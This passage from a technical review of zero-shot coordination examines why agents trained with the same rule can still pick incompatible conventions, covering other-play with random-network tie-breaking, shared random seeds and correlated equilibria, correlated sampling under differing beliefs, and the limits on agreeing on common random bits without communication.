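| Other-play | A list of the problem's symmetries | 0.9 | 22.07 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning | A simulator, turn-taking and a shared reference policy | 0.11 | 24.30 | 2.8 |
| Expected return symmetries | A varied set of good self-play agents | 0.9 | 21.64 | – |
| High-entropy training | A game in which agents can learn while acting fairly randomly | 0.11 | 24.45 | 4.1 |

The scores are for cross-play between separate training runs. The lever-game scores follow from the definitions of the methods. The Hanabi score for off-belief learning comes from a newer six-level version that Forkel and colleagues built for comparison. The Hanabi scores also come from different algorithms and networks, so small differences between them are weak evidence about the training rules. Ruhdorfer and colleagues point out that near-perfect scores have made Hanabi less useful for measuring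 progress.

No rule is best in all three games. The two rules that score highest in Hanabi do no better than self-play in the lever game, and other-play does best in Yokai. This makes it hard for developers to choose a rule before they know which problems their agents will face. Chirra and colleagues report that language-model agents that write their own game-playing programs have since scored 7.3 in the same version of Yokai, well above all of these methods.

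The training rules also differ in how hard they are to apply. Cui and colleagues note that finding a problem's symmetries is computationally hard, and Hanabi is unusual because anyone who knows the game can list its symmetries. High-entropy training needs no such list and little extra code. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, training one two-player Hanabi agent this way took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

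All four rules assume that the developers start from the same description of the problem. In the lever game, suppose one developer correctly records nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, but the other measures one of the better levers as worth 0.99. The second developer's problem now has two unique levers, and other-play trains that developer's agent to pull the one measured at 0.99. The first developer's agent pulls the one worth 0.9, so the two agents never match, and they lose the entire reward because of a one per cent error.

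Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that developers can rarely count on having identical descriptions of a problem in complex real-world settings. They trained agents on many versions of a problem and gave each agent only an approximate description of the version it was playing. They also showed that this is equivalent to solving one larger problem in which the true version is part of the hidden state. The agents learned to work with new partners even when the exact problem was not common knowledge. But developers would presumably still need similar ideas about which versions to include and how large the errors in the descriptions might be.

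A training rule also has to be detailed enough. Other-play was the Yokai method whose versions Wolski and colleagues found to be compatible, so developers who use it may have some freedom in how they write the code.

K-level reasoning seems to be much more sensitive to how it is trained. When Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi, training one level at a time, the first three levels had cross-play scores of only about 1 to 1.5. Cui and colleagues later trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other-play. They think an agent trained with a fixed partner adapts too closely to that partner's habits, and that a partner that keeps changing prevents this. Two developers who agreed only to use k-level reasoning could have ended up with either version.

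## Why can agents with the same training rule still choose incompatible conventions?

A training rule specifies what agents should maximise, but several incompatible policies may reach the same maximum. Hu and colleagues assumed that this would not happen when they argued for other-play. Treutlein and colleagues found a small game in which it does and modified other-play to handle it, but then argued that this modification was not what the field needed.

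### The label-free coordination game

To test the argument for other-play, Treutlein and colleagues turned the developers' situation into a game. The players are the developers, and each one's move is to choose a learning algorithm. The game works as follows:

1. Each developer receives a description of the same problem, but with its own random labels for the players, states, actions and observations.
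2. Each developer's algorithm trains a complete team on that description. The developer keeps one member and discards the rest.
3. The agents that the developers kept play the real problem together, and every developer receives their average score.

The developers all number things from 1 upwards, but each assigns the numbers independently. In one developer's description, two players may match when both pull lever 1, while in another's, player 1's lever 1 may match player 2's lever 2. Both describe the same game, so agreeing to "pull lever 1" doesn't ensure that the players match. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that scores best when every developer uses it.

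Treutlein and colleagues also extended other-play to relabellings that swap the players, so two agents in interchangeable positions cannot rely on a rule such as "player 1 goes first".

### Two levers, pulled twice

In the two-stage lever game, two players each pull one of two levers, see what the other pulled, and then pull again. They score 1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch.

Under other-play, the players have no way to prefer either lever in the first round. They pull at random and match half the time, for an average of 0.

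After a mismatch, the two players match in the second round only if exactly one of them changes levers. Because the players are interchangeable, both must change with the same probability *p*. They then match with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives an average payoff of 4*p*(1 − *p*) − 1. This average is highest at *p* = ½, where it is 0.

After a match, the players can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Each plan guarantees another match. The average totals for the two rounds are:

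- if both repeat or both switch, ½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = ½;
- if one repeats and the other switches, ½(1 − 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = −½.

"Repeat" and "switch" both score ½ under other-play, and no policy scores higher, so a training run may learn either. If runs learn each half the time, agents from separate runs average 0 when paired, the same as if they pulled levers at random in both rounds.

Relabelling does not prevent this because other-play applies one relabelling to the whole game. Swapping the levers turns "pull lever 1 twice" into "pull lever 2 twice", which is still repeating. No relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch", so the agents never train with a partner that follows the other plan.

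The tie arises only because there are two levers. With ten, a player who wanted to switch after a match would have nine others to choose from, so repeating is the only reliable plan.

Letting the relabelling change between rounds might remove the tie, and the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten allowed this in their 1988 theory of how players should choose among equally stable outcomes. But the players could then learn nothing from the first round. With ten levers, they would pull at random both times and average −1.6, whereas players who repeat after a match average −0.7. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that other-play includes too few symmetries and Harsanyi and Selten's theory too many, and ask whether some concept in between would make tie-breaks unnecessary. Muglich and colleagues later proposed broader symmetries in an attempt to improve on those used in other-play.

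High-entropy training avoids the tie because, as Forkel and colleagues proved, enough randomness leaves only one policy for training to reach. In the two-stage lever game, however, that policy is to pull at random in both rounds, which earns 0. Greedification doesn't help, because the two levers are equally likely.

Ties may also matter in larger games. In Hanabi, agents trained with other-play alone score about eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from other-play itself rather than from imperfect training. They did not test this, but one of Hu and colleagues' agents did have a private code that shuffling the colours could not remove.

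### Does an earlier success settle the matter?

Economists had already encountered the same tie. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies players with identical preferences who repeatedly face a coordination problem. In some of its examples, the players use an earlier success as a precedent.

Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that a precedent does not determine how the players should continue. They quote Crawford and Haller's remark that players can stay coordinated "either by repeating those actions, or by alternating deterministically" between the two matching pairs. If one player repeats and the other alternates, they lose the coordination they had reached.

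Playing more rounds does not solve the problem, because any finite record of play fits many plans. For example, two successive matches on the same lever rule out a plan to switch levers after every match, but not a plan to switch after every second match. Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players can learn a convention only if they already share a higher-level convention about how to continue.

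They accept that people usually manage to coordinate, but argue that rationality alone does not explain this. Agents that share only an instruction to maximise a score are in much the same position as the rational players they describe.

### Breaking ties with a random network

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is other-play with tie-breaking. Each developer trains several teams and then uses a common rule to choose one:

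1. Train a number of candidate teams with other-play.
2. Record 2,048 games for each team, shuffling the labels separately for each player.
3. Rewrite the records without labels. A player's first lever becomes 0. The player's next lever becomes 0 if it is the same one and 1 if it is different. After a match, "repeat" therefore always appears as 0, 0 and "switch" as 0, 1.
4. Feed each rewritten record, including the rewards, into a neural network with random weights, which turns it into a single number.
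5. Average these numbers for each team, counting both orders of the players, and keep the team with the highest average.

The network is untrained and serves as a hash function, which gives each input an arbitrary number but always gives the same input the same number. Developers who use the same network will therefore rank "repeat" and "switch" the same way. Sharing a seed for the agents' training would not be enough, because different labels change the training data and so probably the result.

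Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule solves the label-free coordination problem. A suitable rule always chooses a single policy from the incompatible ones, and chooses the same one whatever the labels. If all developers use this algorithm, they get the highest score that other-play allows, which is ½ in the two-stage lever game. No other shared algorithm can do better, and no developer can gain by being the only one to switch.

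They also prove that a random hash function meets these conditions with probability 1 if there are only finitely many kinds of optimal policy and different kinds produce different patterns of play. The proof covers a hash function that also takes the problem description as an input. The experiments used a simpler version without that input.

Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 teams on the two-stage lever game and divided them into ten groups of 32, each representing one developer. They repeated the tie-breaking with 20 different random networks. The 320 teams split almost evenly between the two plans, 163 to 157. The last column below shows the expected results if every run were equally likely to learn either plan.

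| Candidates per developer | Measured cross-play score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary other-play) | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A few candidates are enough because a developer picks the wrong plan only if none of its teams has learned the right one. With eight candidates, the chance of this is 1 in 256. A larger game might have hundreds of incompatible solutions, so developers would need many more candidates to be sure of finding the one the network ranks highest.

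### Is an arbitrary tie-break acceptable?

Treutlein and colleagues think "repeat" is the reasonable plan, but only 4 of their 20 random networks ranked it higher. With the other 16, agents that had just matched would both change levers. These agents coordinate perfectly with each other, but a person would probably pull the same lever again and average −½ with one of them.

The label-free coordination problem does not penalise this, because it scores agents only with partners whose developers use the same algorithm. Yet researchers took up zero-shot coordination largely to avoid arbitrary agreements that strangers do not share. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude that the formal problem, which they had solved, does not capture the field's aim. They would accept a tie-breaking rule only if it followed from a plausible general principle. For example, a rule could favour simpler policies,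 or policies in which a player's successive actions are more closely related. Either could justify "repeat".

They also give the main counterargument. If a central authority can recommend one tie-breaking function to all developers, it doesn't matter that the function is arbitrary. The rule that ships turn right is arbitrary too. A hash function could be more useful than such a rule because it applies to many problems, including ones nobody has listed. The developers would not have to train their agents together or use the same labels.

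This seems a good reply for agents that will meet only each other. It is much weaker if some partners will be people, or agents whose developers never received the recommendation. An authority could test several networks on familiar games and recommend one that makes sensible choices there, such as one of the four that favour "repeat", but this would not guarantee sensible choices in unfamiliar games.

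### A game with no sensible tie-break

Sometimes all the policies that other-play offers seem arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate this with the asymmetric lever game, which has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the players earn 1 if they both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 otherwise. In the last round, they earn 1 if player 1 pulls lever 3, whatever player 2 does.

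This extra task makes the players distinguishable, so a plan can give them different roles. If they mismatch in the first round, one can stay and the other can move to join it. Either can be the one to move, as long as both have the same plan. After a match, they can again both repeat or both switch. This gives four optimal plans, each earning 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 on average. Two agents whose plans differ both on who moves and on what to do after a match always mismatch in the second round, and average 0.

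Tie-breaking again worked well by the formal standard. The cross-play score rose from 0.90 with one candidate to 1.75 with four and 1.97 with 32, out of a maximum of 2.

Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless find it arbitrary to decide who moves based on an unrelated task in the last round. They would prefer both players to choose randomly between levers 1 and 2 after a mismatch. If the players also repeat their choices after a match, this policy earns 0 + ½ + 1 = 1.5. It earns the same with a partner that has a fixed rule about who moves, because one random player is enough to make a match as likely as a mismatch.

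Other-play never produces this policy as a candidate, so no tie-breaking rule can select it. Any algorithm that did learn it would score 1.5 in the label-free coordination problem, below the optimum of 2. Developers therefore score higher on this problem by adopting an arbitrary assignment of roles, even though a more cautious policy would work with a wider range of partners.

In 44% of the training runs, the agents learned that player 2 moves after a mismatch and that both repeat after a match. None of the other three plans appeared in more than 21%. Treutlein and colleagues point out that developers could use this imbalance to break the tie, by choosing the plan that appears most often in their own runs. They would not need a common hash function. The method would be unreliable in the two-stage lever game, though, where the split was 163 to 157.

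### What counts as a general idea?

Treutlein and colleagues would let developers share high-level ideas but not implementation details. They admit that this distinction is vague and hard to define formally.

It can be hard to tell whether a tie-breaking rule is a general idea or an implementation detail. "Keep doing what worked" sounds like a general idea, and a particular random network is clearly an implementation detail, but "prefer the simpler policy" is harder to classify. One developer might measure simplicity by program length and another by how often the agent changes levers, and the two measures could favour different policies. The developers could prevent this by agreeing on a measure, but they would then be sharing an implementation detail.

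An instruction to choose the most natural option has the same weakness. When Hayler and colleagues had language models play the cat and dog game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that turning the light on would usually mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 called "dog" the natural reading.

Some established training rules also depend on details that developers must share. For example, off-belief learning needs a shared reference policy, which Treutlein and colleagues' terms seem to forbid. Anwar and colleagues note that even the usual form of zero-shot coordination assumes that all developers train on identical copies of a simulator. In practice, the developers would have to share the simulator's code or agree on how to write it.

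Another approach is to vary a detail of the training rule and measure whether coordination suffers. Wolski and colleagues did this in Yokai and found that different versions of other-play were compatible. They leave open whether the result holds for other games and training rules, such as off-belief learning.

Their comparison also measures only the additional harm from differences in code. If several versions of other-play all learned "repeat" and "switch" equally often in the two-stage lever game, agents would average 0 with partners from the same version and from other versions. The comparison would show no gap, even though half of the pairs had incompatible plans.

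## What does a shared random seed add?

Developers who cannot agree on the most natural way to break a tie can break it at random, as long as every agent gets the same result. A shared seed ensures this, because every agent feeds the same random number into the same procedure. For example, Treutlein and colleagues used a random network to rank policies.

### Why a seed cannot beat the best plan

If all agents receive the same reward and the developers can agree on a complete plan, a seed cannot raise the best score. Suppose the seed takes the value *s* with probability *w*ₛ, and the agents then follow the joint policy πₛ. Their expected score is

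Σ *w*ₛ *J*(πₛ),

which is a weighted average of the scores of the separate policies. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the developers would do at least as well by finding the best πₛ and using it every time. In the lever game, a seed and a complete plan both earn 1.

*Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shared-randomness policies as the broadest class that agents can carry out without communication or quantum devices. A complete plan belongs to this class because it is a shared-randomness policy whose random number always has the same value. So using a seed more cleverly cannot overcome the limit.

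Teams that must also keep some other quantity within a limit are an exception. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) notes that such teams generally need joint randomisation for the standard solution methods to work. Suppose two robots carry a load together. They earn 10 if both take the bridge, 6 if both take the road, and nothing if they separate, but each may use the bridge on at most half its trips on average. If they always take the same route, it has to be the road, which earns 6. If each robot tosses its own coin, they earn 4 on average. If they share a coin, they take the bridge together half the time and earn 8 on average.

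Because the limit here applies on average, mixing two plans achieves something neither can alone. If the robots could keep a shared count of their trips, they would not need the coin, because they could use the bridge on every second trip.

Khan and Subramanian also prove that agents with joint randomness gain nothing by adding private randomness. The team can produce all the same behaviours by using the shared source alone to choose among deterministic plans.

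### Dividing roles among identical agents

The lever game rewards agents for making the same choice, but agents often need to make different choices, such as when five cleaning robots should each take a different floor. If each robot picks one of five floors at random, the chance that they all pick different floors is 5!/5⁵, or about 3.8%.

A shared seed alone makes this worse, because identical robots that put the same number into the same procedure all choose the same floor and never succeed. They need something that differs between them, such as a number from 1 to 5. The rule "robot *i* takes floor *i*" then always works without a seed. Adding a seed lets the robots rotate the work. Each robot adds the seed to its own number, starting again from 1 after reaching 5. If the seed for the day is 3, robots 1 to 5 take floors 4, 5, 1, 2 and 3. With a new random seed each day, every robot gets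 the dirtiest floor a fifth of the time on average.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) studies the case in which agents have no numbers to tell them apart. It cites a 1980 proof by Dana Angluin that identical processors cannot deterministically take on different roles. The paper tests agents on the XOR game, in which two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Agents that shared one policy, trained with several standard methods, scored 0 when each took its most likely action and 0.5 when they chose at random.

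In Patil and colleagues' solution, each agent draws its own random number and broadcasts it. The numbers rank the agents, and each agent ignores those ranked below it when deciding what to do. This method scored 1 in the two-player game and in a version with three players and three actions. Unlike a shared seed, the random numbers that distinguish the agents are private at first. They become useful only after the agents compare them, which takes a round of communication.

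Developers can hold that round before deployment. If five agents each draw eight random bits, all five strings differ with probability

(1 − 1/256)(1 − 2/256)(1 − 3/256)(1 − 4/256) ≈ 96%,

and the developers can redraw if two are the same. In practice it is simpler to number the agents.

A shared random ordering sometimes adds little because agents' surroundings already give them different observations. In one of Patil and colleagues' games, agents collect food that reappears at random places, so no two agents see quite the same scene. Agents without the ordering did about as well as agents with it. The ordering mattered more when conditions changed. In a combat game, agents that had trained with it won 49.7% of battles in a larger scenario they had never practised, while agents without it won none. But in the original scenario, agents with the ordering won 83.2% of battles, while the others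 won all of them.

Identical agents can also get stuck if they keep correcting their mistakes in the same way. *LoopBench* (2025) tests language-model agents arranged in a ring, where each tries to show a different colour from its neighbours using only two colours. If all the agents start with the same colour and each switches whenever it clashes, they all switch together at every step and keep clashing. The benchmark's comparison methods include a random rule under which each agent updates its colour with a probability of 0.3, so usually only some of them update at once.

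Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate how far private randomness can take identical agents. If *N* agents choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

The best chance of avoiding a clash is again 3.8% for the five robots, so changing the probabilities cannot help them. For two agents and eight targets, it is 7/8. If the two must collect all eight targets without clashing, the number remaining falls from eight to six, four and two, so their chance is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

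The researchers tested this with two copies of a language model that had to collect eight objects in ten steps without communicating. In one version, an agent could take an object only if the other did not choose it at the same time. With randomness switched off, the copies never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". The labels distinguished the agents but did not specify which object each should take. Increasing the randomness led them to choose different objects on some steps, but it hurt performance in another version, where both had to choose the same object.

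Yuan and colleagues then had each agent work out how to divide the objects among the whole team and take the share that belonged to its role. The success rate rose to 99.3% in the version that required different choices, from 40.7% for agents that chose the most useful action. It was 100% in the version that required the same choice. The agents had different labels and a common method for turning those labels into work, and because they were copies of one model, they usually applied the method in the same way. They were not given a seed or a list of who should take what. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agents with different reasoning styles can arrive at different divisions.

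### Agents with little memory

A seed can also help agents that are too simple to carry out the best plan. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) show this in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* with two agents that choose A or B at every step. The world has two states, which the agents cannot tell apart. The agents earn *R* if both choose A in the first state or both choose B in the second, and lose *R* otherwise. Each time they earn *R*, the world switches to the other state.

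| What the agents have | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Private coins and no memory | −*R*/2 |
| A shared coin and no memory | 0 |
| Two memory states each and no coin | *R* |

With private coins, the agents make the right pair of choices only a quarter of the time. With a shared coin, their choices always match and are right half the time. Agents that can remember their last choice alternate between A and B and are always right.

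The shared coin is an example of what Bernstein and colleagues call a correlation device. A correlation device moves at random between a fixed number of states, and every agent sees the current state at each step. It runs independently of the world, so an agent learns nothing from it about what the others have observed. Developers can generate all its random numbers before deployment and give every agent a copy.

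This is consistent with the limit on seeds because the agents draw a new random number at each step. Averaging over fixed memoryless plans would instead have them choose "always A" or "always B" once, and neither plan can keep succeeding as the state changes.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that for any starting state and any team that uses a correlation device, a team without one can do at least as well if its agents have enough memory, and the amount needed is always finite. Nobody knew in general how much extra memory this would take. In the example, using two memory states instead of one works better than adding the device.

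The comparison somewhat favours the device because the device's state does not count towards the agents' memory. An agent that carries a long list of random numbers has to store the list and track its position in it. The memory saving is clearer when the random signal comes from outside the agents or when a small generator can produce it.

### Agents with different interests

The argument that a seed adds nothing also assumes that all players want the same outcome. In the dropped telephone call, they want different outcomes. If one player rings back and the other waits, the one who rings earns 1 and the one who waits earns 2. Game theorists call this kind of game the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment.

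If neither player can expect the other to give way, each may choose at random. The probabilities are stable when both players are indifferent between ringing and waiting. If your partner waits with probability *w*, ringing earns you *w* on average and waiting earns you 2(1 − *w*). These are equal when *w* is 2/3. Each player then earns 2/3 on average, and they miss each other more than half the time.

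With a shared coin, the players can agree that the first rings on heads and the second on tails. Each then earns 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3/2. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a player who deviates while the other follows it gets nothing. A fixed rule such as "the original caller rings" gives the same total, but one player always gets the smaller share. Two firms that would otherwise never settle on a rule may be able to agree to use a coin because it is fair.

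The economist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A random device recommends an action to each player, and the recommendations form an equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating while the others follow theirs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches correlated equilibrium with shared-randomness policies in reinforcement learning.

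Such a device can raise the players' combined payoff in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and choose whether to swerve.

| | Partner swerves | Partner drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | you 6, partner 6 | you 2, partner 7 |
| **You drive on** | you 7, partner 2 | both 0 |

If both randomise privately, the stable outcome is for each to swerve two-thirds of the time, for a combined payoff of 9.333. A better arrangement is to recommend swerving to both half the time, to only the first a quarter of the time, and to only the second the remaining quarter. This raises the combined payoff to 10.5.

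But this works only if each driver sees just its own recommendation. A driver told to swerve then puts the chance that the other was told the same at two-thirds. Swerving earns an average of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, or about 4.67. Driving on earns 7 × 2/3, which is the same, so the driver has no reason to disobey. If it knew the other would swerve, it would drive on and earn 7.

With an ordinary shared seed, each agent could work out the other's recommendation. The drivers could then only mix outcomes that are already stable, and none of these has a combined payoff above 9.333. To reach 10.5, the developers would need a trusted third party to draw the recommendations and give each agent a separate list. An ordinary shared seed is enough in the telephone game, because each player is willing to follow the coin even when it knows what the other will do.

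Rival developers also have to choose the seed fairly. A developer that chooses it alone could try thousands of seeds and submit one that favours its own agents. To avoid this, each developer can contribute a random number, and they can use the sum as the seed. Each should commit to its number in sealed form before seeing the other's, since otherwise the last to reveal its number could determine the seed.

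### Agents with slightly different beliefs

In all these examples, the agents agree about the situation. Agents with different sensors or forecasts may disagree, and a shared seed can reduce the damage this causes.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have to send parts of an order to the same one of three warehouses, and want to spread orders over the suitable ones. Alice believes that warehouse 3 is closed, so she wants to use the warehouses with probabilities P = (1/2, 1/2, 0). Bob believes that all three are open, and wants to use Q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference between their beliefs is the total variation distance,

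*d* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Here it is 1/3.

If they choose independently, they pick the same warehouse with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, which is 1/3. If they could talk, they could raise this to 1 − *d*, or 2/3, while each still used the warehouses in the proportions it wanted. Correlated sampling is the problem of getting close to this with only shared random numbers. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, credit the general solution to Thomas Holenstein, with close variants by earlier researchers. One simple version works as follows:

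1. Draw a line with a section of length 1 for each option.
2. Alice marks the first *p*ᵢ of section *i*, and Bob marks the first *q*ᵢ of it on his own copy.
3. The shared seed generates a series of random points on the line, the same for both.
4. Each agent waits for the first point that falls in its own marked area, and chooses the option whose section it is in.

Alice's marks have a total length of 1, so she chooses each option with exactly the probability she wanted, and the same is true of Bob. The areas that both have marked add up to 1 − *d*, and the areas that at least one has marked add up to 1 + *d*. Now take the first point that lands in anyone's marked area. If it lands where both have marked, they both stop and choose the same option. They therefore agree with probability at least

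(1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*).

If their beliefs differ by 0.01, this is 98%. The figure does not depend on the number of options, so it is the same for a million warehouses as for three.

Another method uses Gumbel sampling. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025) prove in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that it is at least as good for every pair of distributions. The seed gives each option *i* a random number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Alice chooses the option with the smallest value of −ln(*u*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ, and Bob chooses the one with the smallest value of −ln(*u*ᵢ)/*q*ᵢ.

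Suppose the random numbers for the three warehouses are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Then −ln(*u*ᵢ) is 0.69, 0.22 and 0.51. Alice divides the first two by 1/2 and rules out the third, while Bob divides all three by 1/3, and both choose warehouse 2. In this example they disagree only when warehouse 3 has the largest random number, which happens a third of the time, because Bob then chooses it and Alice cannot.

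| Method | Chance that Alice and Bob agree |
|---|---|
| Independent choices | 1/3 |
| Guaranteed minimum for *d* = 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Random points on a line | 7/12 |
| Gumbel sampling | 2/3 |
| Best possible with communication | 2/3 |

### Why the guarantee cannot improve

Gumbel sampling beats the guaranteed minimum here, but Bavarian and colleagues prove that no method can promise more for every pair of distributions. They consider a simpler task. Alice and Bob each receive a random set of options, and each has to choose one from its own set. Every option appears in Alice's set with probability *p*, and independently in Bob's with the same probability. The proof then goes as follows:

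1. Averaged over these random sets, some fixed method does at least as well as any random one, for the same reason that a seed cannot beat the best plan.
2. Whatever fixed method Bob uses, Alice does best by choosing the option in her set that he chooses most often. This amounts to ranking all the options and taking the first one she has.
3. Bob's best reply is to use the same ranking.
4. They then agree on the option ranked *i*-th if both have it and neither has any option ranked above it. The probability is *p*²(1 − *p*)^(2(*i* − 1)), and the sum over all options is at most *p*/(2 − *p*).

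With many options, two such sets almost always have about *pn* members each and share about *p*²*n*. So if Alice and Bob each choose evenly from their own set, the distance between their distributions is about 1 − *p*. Substituting *d* = 1 − *p* into *p*/(2 − *p*) gives (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*), which is the guarantee.

A better method may still exist for particular kinds of disagreement. Ronald Rivest found one for two agents whose sets of options are equal in size, have exactly one option in common, and together cover all the options. With five options each and nine in total, agents using his method agree one time in five, compared with one time in nine when they choose from a shared random ranking.

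### Near-ties and rounding errors

Correlated sampling can also help when rounding errors disrupt ordering conventions. Suppose Alice values two plans at 10 each, Bob values them at 9.99 and 10, and their ordering convention therefore always leads them to choose different plans.

They could instead choose each plan with a probability proportional to exp(*value*/*T*), as in off-belief learning, and use Gumbel sampling with a shared seed. If *T* is 1, Alice gives each plan a probability of 50% and Bob gives them 49.75% and 50.25%, so they agree 99.75% of the time. With this method, a small difference in beliefs causes only a small chance of disagreement, whereas always taking the best plan can make them disagree every time.

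However, the agents sometimes choose a worse plan. If a third plan were worth 8, they would choose it about 6% of the time. A smaller *T* would make this less frequent, but it would make the agents more sensitive to errors. If *T* is 0.01, Alice and Bob agree only 77% of the time. Developers therefore need some idea of how large the errors are before they choose *T*.

Language models already choose words by sampling, so copies could share a seed for this too. Daliri and colleagues applied their method to a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. In their tests, the two models often agreed almost as frequently with Gumbel sampling as with methods that let them share their probabilities. Even a high rate of agreement may not be enough for a long text. If two copies agree on each word 98% of the time, they produce the same 100 words only about 13% of the time,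 and after the first difference they are continuing different texts. It would be safer to use the seed for one short choice at the end, such as which warehouse to use.

### Can agents find a common seed after deployment?

Agents without a shared seed might try to make one from something they can all observe, such as the flicker of a lamp or the noise in a radio signal. This works badly if their observations differ even slightly.

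Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, suppose that Alice sees a long string of random bits and Bob sees a copy in which each bit is wrong with probability ε. Alice and Bob want to produce the same *k* random bits without communicating. The obvious method is for both to copy the first *k* bits they see, which succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. With 128 bits and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%.

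It might seem that an error-correcting code would help, since the agents can agree on one beforehand. Each could round its string to the nearest codeword, so that small differences disappeared. But some strings lie close to the boundary between two codewords, and there a single wrong bit sends the agents to different ones. Bogdanov and Mossel prove that no method can succeed with a probability above

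2^(−*k*ε/(1 − ε)),

which is about 41% in this example. They do construct a code that beats simple copying, but only when the chance of agreement is already small.

*Communication for Generating Correlation* (Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, 2019) reviews a 1975 proof by Hans Witsenhausen that agents with noisy copies of a random seed cannot be certain of agreeing on even one random bit without communicating. Communication makes reliable agreement possible, but *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues, 2018) shows that to agree on *k* bits, the agents have to exchange a number of bits proportional to *k*.

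These results matter most for long seeds. Two agents that put almost identical 128-bit numbers into a random number generator get unrelated results. But choosing among eight plans takes only three bits, and with a 1% error rate per bit, all three are copied correctly 97% of the time. Agents without a seed should therefore take only as many bits as they need and use them directly to choose a plan.

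The impossibility results also do not apply if part of what the agents see is exactly the same for all of them. A date, an order number or a published lottery result can serve as a seed because it comes in distinct values that every agent can read without error. A temperature is much less suitable because, even if the agents round it to the nearest degree, one may read 20.49 and round to 20 while another reads 20.51 and rounds to 21.

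### Public seeds in recent training methods

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a public seed for agents that learn from recordings of other teams. In a version of the XOR game, the recordings contain two good joint actions equally often. In one, the first agent chooses −1 and the second +1, and in the other they do the reverse. If each agent independently imitates its own part, it chooses each action half the time, so the two agents make a valid pair only half the time. With one shared random bit, both know which joint action to carry out, and they always succeed. In general, ⌈log₂ *K*⌉ shared bits are enough to choose among *K* equally common patterns of teamwork.

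The agents could also have succeeded without a seed if the first always chose −1 and the second always chose +1. They need the shared bit only because their task is to reproduce each pattern as often as it appears in the recordings. That aim is sensible when a developer does not yet know which pattern is best or wants to divide the work, but the example is not evidence that randomness raises the highest possible reward. Lee and colleagues add that a public signal is not always available in deployment, and leave open how often it would be.

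### Lost synchronisation and leaked seeds

Even a shared seed can stop working. A random number generator uses the seed to produce a series of numbers, and the agents' choices reliably match only if both agents are at the same place in it. If one agent restarts, or uses a number for a decision that its partner never faced, all its later choices come from a different place in the series than its partner's. Two agents choosing among the nine better levers would then match one time in nine, as if they had no seed, and they may not be able to tell why.

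A safer method is to compute each random number from the seed and a name for the decision, such as "order 5521, choice of warehouse". An agent that misses one order can still coordinate with the others on the next. Lee and colleagues' agents similarly rebuild the shared signal at every step from a public seed for that step. The agents still have to agree on the name or the step. If one calls the decision "order 5521" and another "order 05521", they will get unrelated numbers. The developers also need to specify the generator, because different software can turn the same seed into different numbers.

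A leaked seed does no harm in a common-payoff game, and could help a newcomer join. A leak matters when someone wants to predict the agents. Suppose two security robots guard a building with two gates. An intruder tries one gate each night, and both robots must be there to stop him. If they always guard the same gate, an intruder who has watched them will use the other. If each robot privately picks a gate at random, both are at the right one a quarter of the time. With a secret shared seed, they choose the same random gate each night and stop the intruder half the time. The limit on seeds does not apply here because the intruder responds to the plan.

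If the intruder obtains the seed, the robots never succeed, which is worse than choosing privately. When the chance of a leak is *q*, robots that share a seed stop the intruder with probability (1 − *q*)/2, so sharing a seed is better than choosing privately only if *q* is below 1/2. The robots cannot agree on a new seed without a communication channel. Their developers can load a separate seed for each night and have the robots delete each one after use, but an intruder who captures a robot would still get the seeds for all later nights.

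## Can agents rely on options that stand out?

Two agents without a shared seed can still match if both choose the option that stands out, such as the lever whose payoff differs from the rest. Most real options also have names, locations and reputations, which people use to coordinate with strangers.

### Schelling's focal points

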